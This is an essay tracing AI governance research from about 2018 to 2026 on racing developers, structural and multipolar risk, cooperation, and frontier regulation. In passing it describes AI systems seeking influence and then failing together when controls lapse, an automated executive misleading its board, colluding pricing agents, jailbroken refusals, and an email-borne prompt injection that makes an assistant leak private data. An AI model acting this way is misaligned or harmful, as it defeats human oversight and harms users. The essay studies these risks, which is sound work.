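Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. If µ is 10 and *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In most cases, though, disaster is less likely in the model when teams are fewer and friendlier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended that groups merge, and OpenAI echoed the idea in its 2018 charter.

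Armstrong and colleagues model a race between many teams and assume that the first AI will be so powerful that the race ends when one team builds it. A researcher who uses the model to study competition therefore assumes that the competition will not last. If the runner-up could still sell a good product a month later, each team would lose less by being careful. But the second and third AIs could also cause disasters, which the model does not include. So it is hard to say whether a lasting multipolar world would be safer or more dangerous than the race in the model.

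Dafoe's main hypothesis about races was that they are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. This matches the case in which the teams see everyone's capabilities and *e* is 1, where the leader's safety level equals its margin, up to a maximum of 1. He was not sure that close races are generally more dangerous, and he cited an economic model in which racers compete hardest when they are far apart. But he concluded that, if close races are more dangerous, leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. He was studying the case of several comparable actors partly because he thought it might be the worst one.

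How bad that case is also depends on how much extra money or time safety requires. Dafoe calls the problem easy if preventing a catastrophe adds 1% to 10% to the cost of a system, medium if it adds 10% to 100%, and hard if it adds more. Close rivals can probably all afford a precaution that adds 2%. But if making a system safe takes two more years after it already works, even a fairly large lead may be too short.

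### Risks from the situation itself

In the race model, each team does what is best for itself, and together they produce a danger that none of them wants. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called dangers like this *structural risks*. At the time, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, in which somebody acts unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Structural risk was a third category, which arises when technology changes people's circumstances so that even careful and well-meaning people face pressure to make dangerous choices. The 2018 agenda had briefly described something similar as "AI systemic risks".

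One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would have been about the same if a single person or company had behaved differently. If so, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a European power had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to start and widen the First World War. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, but the trains worked as their designers intended. Similarly, if AI made nuclear-armed submarines and missile launchers easier to find, a government might fear losing its own and strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

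Circumstances also affect how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

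This argument does not depend on takeoff. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from rivalries that already exist, and they note that companies in one country answer to a common government while states do not. They recommend bringing more social scientists and historians into AI policy and working on shared rules, since no company or country can remove a structural risk alone. Their argument is a good reason to study several actors, but it does not imply that they will be evenly matched. Pressure can also arise within one actor, as some of the pressure on Uber's engineers did.

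The distinction between an accident and a structural failure is also unclear. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Dafoe has used the same aircraft as an example of competition leading a firm to take excessive risks. Both descriptions seem right, and it is possible both to punish Boeing and to change the incentives of every aircraft maker.

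### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in Dafoe's group, questioned the arguments that had brought many people into the field, first in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, and at more length in a podcast interview in July 2020. He thought Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe relied heavily on a sudden jump from fairly weak AI to an extremely capable system. If progress is gradual, people should see weaker systems misbehave first, which would give them time and a strong reason to fix the problem.

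Garfinkel also objected to the idea that a highly capable system would be given its goals only after its abilities were built. In practice, developers shape a system's abilities and behaviour together. If a cleaning robot wrecks the house, it doesn't yet do its job well, and its maker will keep working on it. He still thought AI safety and governance deserved more attention, but he wanted better arguments for them.

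Unlike most of Dafoe's arguments, these are about takeoff, but they concern whether people will keep control of AI and have little to do with how many developers there will be. A gradual takeoff could give one dominant company plenty of warning and time to correct its systems, but it could also give ten companies the same warning, with each afraid to stop and fix the problem while the other nine carried on. A reader could therefore accept all of Garfinkel's arguments and still worry about races between developers.

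### Three perspectives in 2020

Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, published in September 2020, revises the agenda by comparing three perspectives on advanced AI. In the *superintelligence perspective*, an AI agent becomes vastly more capable than people. The main tasks are to make it safe, keep its developers from racing, and decide who should control it and share in its benefits. In the *ecology perspective*, for which he cited Drexler and Hanson, there are many kinds of AI system. In the third perspective, AI is a *general-purpose technology*, like steam power or electricity, which changes most of the economy and society through fairly ordinary uses.

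The third perspective was not new to Dafoe. The abstract of the 2018 agenda begins by calling AI "a potent general purpose technology", and he repeated the idea in his conference slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019). But superintelligence had become one perspective among three. Dafoe wrote that it was most useful for thinking about a fast takeoff, and that its critics believed it assumed too much about what advanced AI would be like.

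In this essay, takeoff does affect what people should study. Dafoe argued that if an AI agent might soon gain a decisive strategic advantage through rapid self-improvement, people should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. If the other two perspectives are closer to the truth, the danger is spread over many more situations, and existing governments and markets will influence the outcome more. He did not claim that the evidence favoured either view, and he recommended a broad mix of research because he was so uncertain.

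The general-purpose perspective does not imply a particular number of developers either. Electricity transformed towns whether they had one power company or several. But the perspective does make governments, armies and ordinary businesses part of the subject, so a researcher who adopts it will naturally study many actors, whoever builds the best AI.

Dafoe doubted that anyone could write a useful plan for the international control of AI many years in advance. He compared AI to nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the need for global control. But the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have foreseen, such as espionage, the disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the negotiators. Dafoe therefore estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from the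 expertise, contacts and reputations that researchers build while doing it, rather than from its written results.

One reader of the essay challenged its claim that competition leads people to neglect safety. The reader argued that car makers compete by advertising safety, and that they neglected seat belts because few customers wanted them. In the reader's view, competition lowers safety too far only when the harm falls on other people. Dafoe replied that by safety he meant the precautions that do not help a competitor to win. He added that rivals will take excessive risks, even when they would suffer the harm themselves, if the prize is large and the contest close. If one of them is far ahead or far behind, extra effort hardly changes the result, so there is little reason to take such risks.

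In a multipolar world, rivals that sell AI to the public may compete to make it reliable, since customers notice when it fails. They have much less reason to compete on protecting against a disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

By then, Dafoe's group was mostly studying problems that involve several actors. In its annual report for 2020, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) listed 9 core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. They had worked on cooperation between AI systems, national security and competition law, companies' intellectual property strategies, and AI in China. They had also studied the windfall clause, which is mainly useful if one or a very few companies become enormously rich.

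### The Handbook chapter

Dafoe revised his framework again around 2022, in chapter 1 of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen and colleagues, 2024). He still views AI as a general-purpose technology, but now also as an information technology and an "intelligence technology". The last category includes older aids to thinking and deciding, such as the abacus, bureaucracies and markets.

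The view of AI as an information technology gives two reasons to expect a small number of strong developers. First, training a new model often costs orders of magnitude more than running one copy of it, which favours a few large firms. Second, information leaks, which makes it difficult for a leader to stay alone. Dafoe notes that a rival may catch up much faster just from learning that something is possible, and that employees can disclose secrets or copy files. Neither effect requires a gradual takeoff, though a very short one would leave less time for leaks.

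Dafoe's argument about states comes from international relations. Scholars in that field say the great powers exist in *anarchy*, meaning that no authority above them can make and enforce laws. When each state arms itself for protection, the others feel less safe. Even if one company won in every country, several states could remain rivals under these conditions.

To estimate how much risk such rivals might accept, Dafoe treats the race as an auction in which the bids are risks of catastrophe, and every bidder forfeits their bid but only the highest bidder wins. In the simplest version, each of two leaders privately values the prize at some number *v*, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In equilibrium each bids *v*²/2, so the average bid is 1/6, a third of the average value of the prize. Dafoe concludes that if winning would improve on the present as much as a nuclear war would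 worsen it, a rational leader should be willing to keep racing until the chance of nuclear war reaches 33%.

That figure depends on what the leaders know. If the prize has the same value for both and both know it, each bids half that value on average, so together they gamble as much as the prize is worth. Better information makes the race worse, as it usually does in the 2013 model. The auction also has only one prize, so it again describes several actors competing to dominate.

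Dafoe thought a real race could be worse than the auction. Leaders may be overconfident, or see backing down as humiliating. If experts disagree about what makes AI safe, each side may believe it is being careful and the other is reckless. He also judged AI harder to control than nuclear weapons in several respects. It has far more civilian uses, its risks are harder to see, and the know-how is much more widely spread. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, a 300th warhead adds little to its strength, but each improvement in AI may keep adding to it.

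Dafoe is also more pessimistic about China in the chapter than in the agenda. In 2018 he thought relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with earlier arms races, and he counted this in favour of an agreement. In the Handbook he described the separation of their supply chains and American efforts to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China. This made a world with at least two AI powers easier to imagine, because of trade policy rather than the shape of takeoff. The chapter's main text does not mention Drexler, and it cites Christiano only on the "greedy patterns" that may spread through competition.

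Dafoe did not come to see a multipolar world as a good long-term outcome. He suspected that increasingly powerful technology and great-power competition are incompatible in the long run, and that the world may eventually need strong global institutions, though he warned that these could become totalitarian. A body that could enforce its rules on every great power would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

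## Research on cooperation and failure among many actors, 2019 to 2021

While Dafoe's group asked how companies and states might avoid a dangerous race, other researchers were working out what could go wrong among many actors. Some studied rival developers, and others studied large numbers of AI systems acting for different people, which is a separate problem, as with Drexler's services. Most assumed there would be many actors, without arguing for it at length, and asked what would follow.

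### Safety as a collective-action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why AI companies might take less care than they themselves would like. All three worked at OpenAI. They used "responsible development" to mean keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, which can require a company to delay or abandon a product.

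In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish companies that sell dangerous products. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex neural network, and even its developers may misjudge it. The harm often falls on people who never bought the product. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company from risking a disaster so large that it could never pay for the damage.

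Race dynamics add to the problem. When all the companies shift time and money from safety to speed, they finish in about the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a *collective-action problem* because everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies race too, but Askell and colleagues thought regulation and liability had set a minimum safety standard for them.

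The argument holds only if being first is an advantage, and the paper acknowledges that it may not be. A company that arrives late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better.

### Changing one payoff at a time

Askell and colleagues present the choice as a payoff table, using letters for the payoffs. With invented numbers, it might look like this for two companies, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

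| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| A cuts corners | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies would rather both be careful and get 8 each than both cut corners and get 3 each. But suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 to A, and cutting corners is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5. So A cuts corners, and if B reasons the same way, both end up with 3.

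The paper names five factors that make cooperation more likely. In this example, a modest change in any one of them is enough to change A's best choice:

| Factor | What changes | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing | 4 | 5 |
| High trust | The chance that B is careful rises from 50% to 80% | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Shared upside | If both are careful, A gets 11 instead of 8 | 5.5 | 5 |
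| Low exposure | If only A is careful, A gets 3 instead of 0 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Low advantage | If only A cuts corners, A gets 4 instead of 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Shared downside | If both cut corners, A gets 0 instead of 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

A fine for careless companies changes the last two factors at once, because it applies whatever the rival does. Trust alone may not be enough. If cutting corners against a careful rival were worth 10 to A instead of 7, A would do so even if it were certain that B would be careful. Askell and colleagues, like Dafoe, expected close races to make cutting corners more tempting.

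Real companies make such choices repeatedly, so they can reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one, which should make cooperation easier than in the table. But companies may not know whether a rival has kept its word, and they may neglect safety without deciding to.

Askell and colleagues cite Christiano's essay and AI Impacts' review only in a footnote on whether AI progress will be discontinuous. Most of their argument holds whether or not it is. If progress jumps, customers and courts will react too late, so companies will need rules in advance. They add that the same may be true if progress is continuous but very fast. Companies might then choose only once whether to cooperate, with no later chance to reward each other or retaliate.

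They also accept that a company might gain a decisive advantage through rapid progress without a jump. They cite economic research suggesting that long research races tend to end with one entrenched leader. Their analysis therefore covers a period in which several companies are closely matched, without predicting how long it will last.

### Claims that outsiders can check

The paper recommends that companies correct false beliefs about one another, work together on safety research, open more of their work to scrutiny, and support rewards for high standards. It compares two earlier attempts at self-regulation, the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power plants, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The institute is generally considered more successful, probably in part because it has an agreement with a government regulator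 that can impose penalties.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) looked for ways to make developers' promises to be careful checkable, since a promise does little to reassure a rival that cannot check it. Its many contributors included Dafoe and people from OpenAI, universities and think tanks. The paper proposed changes to institutions, software and hardware. Outside auditors could examine a developer's safety work, and developers could share records of accidents and pay people who found flaws. Software could keep a log of how a system was built and used. Better measurement of computing power could help show how large a training run had been.

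A company might promise not to train any model above a certain size until it finishes its safety tests. Rivals have little reason to believe a press release, but they might believe an auditor who had seen reliable records from the company's chips. In the payoff table, such an audit raises trust. It also lowers the advantage of cheating, because a company that cheats is more likely to be caught and to lose its rivals' cooperation.

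Askell and colleagues did not want full openness to outside checking, since it could expose private data or help people misuse a system. A company would also resist showing auditors anything that might help competitors. Some of the measures for checking developers later became legal duties, which reduced the need for rivals to trust one another.

### Failure without a takeover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano also described two ways AI might go wrong in the gradual takeoff he expected. He rejected the usual picture, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

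In one of them, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are. An AI system trained to reduce reports might succeed partly by discouraging victims from coming forward. If companies and governments use such measures to run more and more of the world, people could slowly lose the ability to steer it, even as the figures improve.

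The other possible failure is more sudden. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence can gain it by scoring well, because people will then give it more responsibility. Many such systems might behave impeccably for years, then all fail at about the same time if a war or natural disaster disrupted the usual controls.

Both stories depend on AI being in use throughout society before the catastrophe, as Christiano predicted in his essay on takeoff, but not on how many companies or governments own it. One government could run every police force on bad statistics, and one developer's models could all fail together because they are copies. The stories gave safety researchers a reason to think about many AI systems, but not about many comparable developers.

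### One or many people, one or many systems

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) explicitly distinguished people from AI systems. It assessed 29 areas of AI research by how much they might help humanity survive. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger at the Montreal institute Mila.

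"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is concerned with *prepotent* AI, meaning AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was in use. Prepotent AI need not be superintelligent, since a network of fairly ordinary systems could be prepotent if people depended on it too heavily to turn it off.

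To sort the research problems, Critch and Krueger counted the people giving instructions and the AI systems receiving them:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or group | *Single/single*: an assistant does what its user wants | *Single/multi*: a company's many agents work together as it intends |
| Several people or groups | *Multi/single*: one system serves a city whose residents disagree | *Multi/multi*: rival companies' systems compete and make deals |

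Most research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, concerns the single/single case. Critch thought the other cases needed more attention. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he discussed the view that extinction is most likely to result from externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A buyer and seller may both be happy with a system that endangers everyone else.

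According to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential*, the agenda also lists conditions that would make a catastrophe more likely, including unsafe development races and an economy in which AI systems have so much buying power that people can no longer bid for what they need. The summary also reports a worry that solving single/single problems might lead companies to deploy powerful AI sooner.

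Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argued that work on alignment was generally unhelpful for human survival. He assumed that a company releases a product once it is reliable enough. If the company wants 99% reliability and better alignment research gets it there a year sooner, the product is no safer on release and the world has had one year less to prepare.

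Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities. If reliability becomes cheaper, they will invest in more of it, just as people may buy a better car when cars become cheaper. Critch answered that reliability dominates real release decisions, so he thought treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. Neither offered data. Which view is right probably varies between products, and Christiano's fits best where customers notice and pay for reliability well above the minimum.

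### AI systems that can cooperate

Dafoe and a group of DeepMind researchers addressed the multi/multi case in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Many of the best-known successes in AI had come in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Most dealings between people, companies and countries involve both common and conflicting interests, and the group wanted more research on AI for such situations.

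"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" divided the ability to cooperate into four parts: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose two self-driving lorries from rival firms meet on a narrow mountain road. Neither firm wants a crash, but each wants its own lorry to go first. Each lorry needs to understand what the other is likely to do and to signal its own plans. If one gives way in return for going first next time, the other must be able to make a promise it will keep. A rule that lorries going uphill have priority is a simple institution that removes the need to negotiate.

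The abilities that help AI systems cooperate can also do harm. Companies that fix prices are cooperating against their customers, and a system that can make a believable promise can usually make a believable threat. Better cooperation between AI systems is therefore safe only if somebody protects the people outside their agreements.

The project began as a workshop proposal that the organisers circulated from 4 June 2020, a few days after Critch and Krueger published their agenda. The paper's acknowledgements list Critch, Garfinkel, Shah and Bostrom for discussions or comments. Because so few people were involved and they talked to one another so often, it is difficult to credit any one essay with turning the field's attention to many actors.

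### The production web

Critch's agenda had few concrete stories, so he wrote some. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined humanity dying out without any one person or machine being the main cause. The longest story, which he called the production web, goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers publish a new planning algorithm, and competing firms use it to make software that can do a manager's job.
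2. Companies that automate their management make faster and better deals. Others have to do the same or fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until together they can operate without anyone outside the group.
4. They replace their remaining workers, with generous payments, and sell people a great wealth of cheap goods.
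5. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. They also struggle to show harm in court, because consumers seem to be doing so well.
6. People finally realise that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, but by then the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

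In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate and governments demand better reports, but countries with loose rules attract the most productive companies, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. The ending is the same each time. Critch concluded that the cause was competitive pressure to produce, whichever company or country took each step. He called this kind of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if the person in front changes or someone wanders off for a moment.

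If Critch is right, fixing one AI system or closing one company would not help much, because another would take its place. People would have to reduce the pressure, perhaps through agreements between companies or countries. Critch thought such measures would complement work on individual systems.

Critch also separated the number of actors from the speed of takeoff more clearly than most earlier writers. One of his production-web stories takes about two years and involves automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency. In another fast story, two countries build AI to watch each other's weapons, and both threaten total retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Critch asked readers not to focus on takeoff speed, because he believed the same processes could arise in a fast or a slow takeoff.

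Critch thought that competition might favour such runaway production, but he assumed that there would be competitors, and his stories don't show that a multipolar world is likely. Power also doesn't stay evenly spread in all of them. In the digital-currency version, three organisations end up dividing the Earth between them.

### Whether aligned systems would coordinate for their owners

Christiano had already given his main reply in the discussion of Critch's 2020 post. He wrote that an AI system that does what its owner wants can help the owner negotiate or draft agreements. Within existing institutions, a government or company could have AI that served the whole organisation, and systems representing different people could deal with one another in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that many serious problems would remain, but he thought better institutions would do more to solve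 them than most of the technical research Critch recommended.

Critch answered that giving everyone a more capable servant does not automatically make society healthier and might make existing conflicts worse. He wanted AI that fits into society, by which he meant that outsiders could see how it worked and whether it was fair and beneficial. Otherwise people would fight over what each system was doing, which would add to the competitive pressure.

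The production web sharpened the disagreement. Christiano could not see why companies whose AI served their shareholders would end up killing those shareholders. He argued that an automated chief executive working for its board would warn the board of what was coming and propose a deal with other companies. Critch imagined that boards would tell their systems to consult them less, because consultation was slow and rivals had given it up, even as every board wished the others would stop. To Christiano, a system that kept its board happy while leading it towards disaster was a standard example of misaligned AI, and so a reason to work on alignment.

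Christiano also thought competition would remove human values only very slowly. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the share falls by only about 31%. This is a good answer to the claim that caring for people is too expensive. It is less reassuring if rivals can seize the group's property, and Christiano named insecure property and war as the more obvious dangers.

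Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with Bostrom, took Christiano's side. He pointed out that a few governments controlled a large part of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. If their AI advisers honestly told them that unregulated competition would kill them, these governments would have the power to stop it and be few enough to strike a bargain. Shulman thought this could change if AI allowed small firms and countries to match the great powers. His argument implies that a world with three or four leading actors is much safer than one with hundreds, though both are multipolar.

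Contrary to Christiano's view, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even well-aligned systems could fail catastrophically when they bargain with one another, and that people cannot safely leave this problem for the systems to solve. Critch's example of two countries shows how this might happen. Each system retaliates automatically, exactly as its government ordered, and by then it is too late for better advice. Developers could prepare by making their systems compatible or by building a single system together, which would leave fewer independent powers.

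Christiano's reply works well against the production web as Critch described it, because that scenario requires almost every company's AI to fail its own owners. It works less well against the problem Askell and colleagues described. Two companies can know that they would be better off if both were careful, and still cut corners because neither can rely on the other. Honest AI advisers would help them write an agreement and perhaps monitor it, but the companies would need to sign it before one of them had too large a lead to want it.

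### What researchers believed in 2020

A survey gives some idea of how common these concerns were. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. Some of those contacted worked independently, and the rest were at leading organisations, including AI Impacts, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Critch's centre at Berkeley.

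They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents then divided the probability between five scenarios and "other":

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically |
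| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI pursues easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence |
| War | AI makes a war between humans much worse, or causes one that would not have happened |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |

The median estimates were close together, at between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but individual researchers' estimates varied widely. Almost two-thirds of them gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. A quarter put the "Superintelligence" scenario at 5% or below, and another quarter put it at 20% or above. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (complete certainty).

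By 2020, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which one machine suddenly takes over, since their first year in AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may still have believed in a fast takeoff but come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. Respondents also had to recall their earlier views, and they had entered the field in different years, so the figure cannot show whether the change came before or after the 2018 essays.

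The survey does not support the claim that a multipolar future had become the default. No scenario had replaced the old favourite, and the median respondent still gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. The survey also did not ask how many developers there would be, and this cannot be inferred from the scenarios. Several AI systems could fail even if they all had one owner, and a terrorist could misuse AI whether there was one developer or twenty. Since every answer assumed a catastrophe, the results show what researchers feared, which may differ from what they thought most likely.

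### Losing influence gradually

Krueger later helped to develop the concern about competition into a longer argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper claims that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved without any jumps and no AI system plotted to take over. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already made part of the case in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build on one another until society cannot recover.

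Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people at all. People exert some pressure deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think most of the pressure comes from institutions' need for people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so none of them can ignore people for long.

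AI could end that dependence. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to one that does not. Workers have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI will soon have. As wages fall, people have less to spend as consumers. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes reinforce one another, because rich AI companies can buy political influence and use it to remove the rules that protect human workers.

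The result might look like prosperity for a long time. In the milder version, people live well on investments or government payments while AI makes more and more of the economic decisions. In the worse version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people cannot afford to live.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a more general version of the production web. It partly answers Christiano, because AI that serves its owner faithfully is little help to someone who owns no AI, has no job and lives in a country that no longer needs taxes from workers. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

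The argument assumes competition, but the developers need not be similar in strength. One company could supply all the AI while thousands of other businesses competed to replace their workers with it. A single world government might be able to stop the process by restricting automation, though its rulers would also need ordinary people less than before. In this argument, the number of competing users therefore matters at least as much as the number of developers.

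*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticizes the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human institutions change around it. AI development needs investors, stable power supplies and international trade in chips. If people lose their incomes and governments stop working properly, progress might therefore slow or stop before people have lost all their influence. But it might continue if AI companies can protect their own supplies, as the companies in Critch's production web do.

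### Failures inside groups of agents

Researchers have also started to classify and observe failures between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to reach a deal that would suit them all. In collusion, systems cooperate when people do not want them to, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

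The first kind is the easiest to study, because companies already run teams of language-model agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study described in Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), labelled what went wrong in 1,600 records of teams built on seven software frameworks and found 14 types of failure. Some came from poor instructions or badly designed roles, some from agents that ignored or misunderstood one another, and others from teams that stopped without properly checking their work.

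All the agents in such a team work for the same user, so these failures belong in Critch and Krueger's single/multi case. They show that AI systems can fail to coordinate even without rival owners. They provide little evidence about how the AI systems of hostile companies or countries would behave, because those systems would have reasons to mislead one another and could also misunderstand one another. The study also counts failures on ordinary tasks, which usually result in a wrong answer or wasted computing time. Rival developers and governments have not yet let researchers observe their most capable systems bargaining over issues that could lead to war.

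## Regulation of several frontier developers, 2023 to 2026

Most of the cooperation research of 2019 to 2021 relied on developers to make promises and let outsiders check whether they kept them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed that governments set the rules. The 24 researchers who wrote it included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and people from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, had also worked with Amanda Askell on the 2019 paper about cooperation.

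"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines a *frontier AI model* as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew what the model could do. The paper leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, on the grounds that other laws could cover them.

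### Three problems

The first problem is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers use more computing power, a model's average error falls smoothly, but the model may suddenly get much better at a particular task, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian. Users also discover abilities after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine.

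Some researchers think the way models are scored creates these jumps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90% to 99%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 0.1% to 35% to 90%, which looks much more sudden. Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict it.

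This makes it hard to read the proposal as an application of Christiano's essay. A jump on one task is compatible with a continuous takeoff, but the proposal bases its case for regulation on surprises, whereas Christiano based his case on smooth progress.

The second problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model. Users find ways around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out the user's private data. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, and a developer often cannot tell which use a customer has in mind.

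The third problem is proliferation. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues give five examples of how quickly abilities had spread:

| Original model | How its abilities spread | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates faces | NVIDIA published the model for anyone to copy | Immediate |
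| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted it online against Meta's terms | About a week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers tried to imitate it for under $600 | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind built Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Other researchers built and published a similar model | About 2 years |

Only Gopher is a clear case of one leading developer catching up with another. StyleGAN and LLaMA spread as copies, and later research suggested that the method behind the ChatGPT imitation does not reproduce the larger model's abilities. The seven-month gap runs from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in May 2020 to DeepMind's development of Gopher that December. DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year, so the gap seemed to the public to be 19 months. One case is little evidence that leading developers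 will stay close to one another, and the paper warns that its examples may not be typical.

### Standards, reporting and enforcement

The proposal has three building blocks. Developers, academics and civil society groups would draw up safety standards, which governments could later make compulsory. Developers would register and report on their work, and regulators would audit them and protect whistleblowers. The third block is a way to enforce the standards, the mildest being voluntary certification. A stricter option is an authority that can fine companies, and the strictest is to require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one.

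Anderljung and colleagues thought licences would be justified only for the riskiest work and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They considered requiring a licence to train a model because someone could steal it before its release, or the developer might use it internally and never release it.

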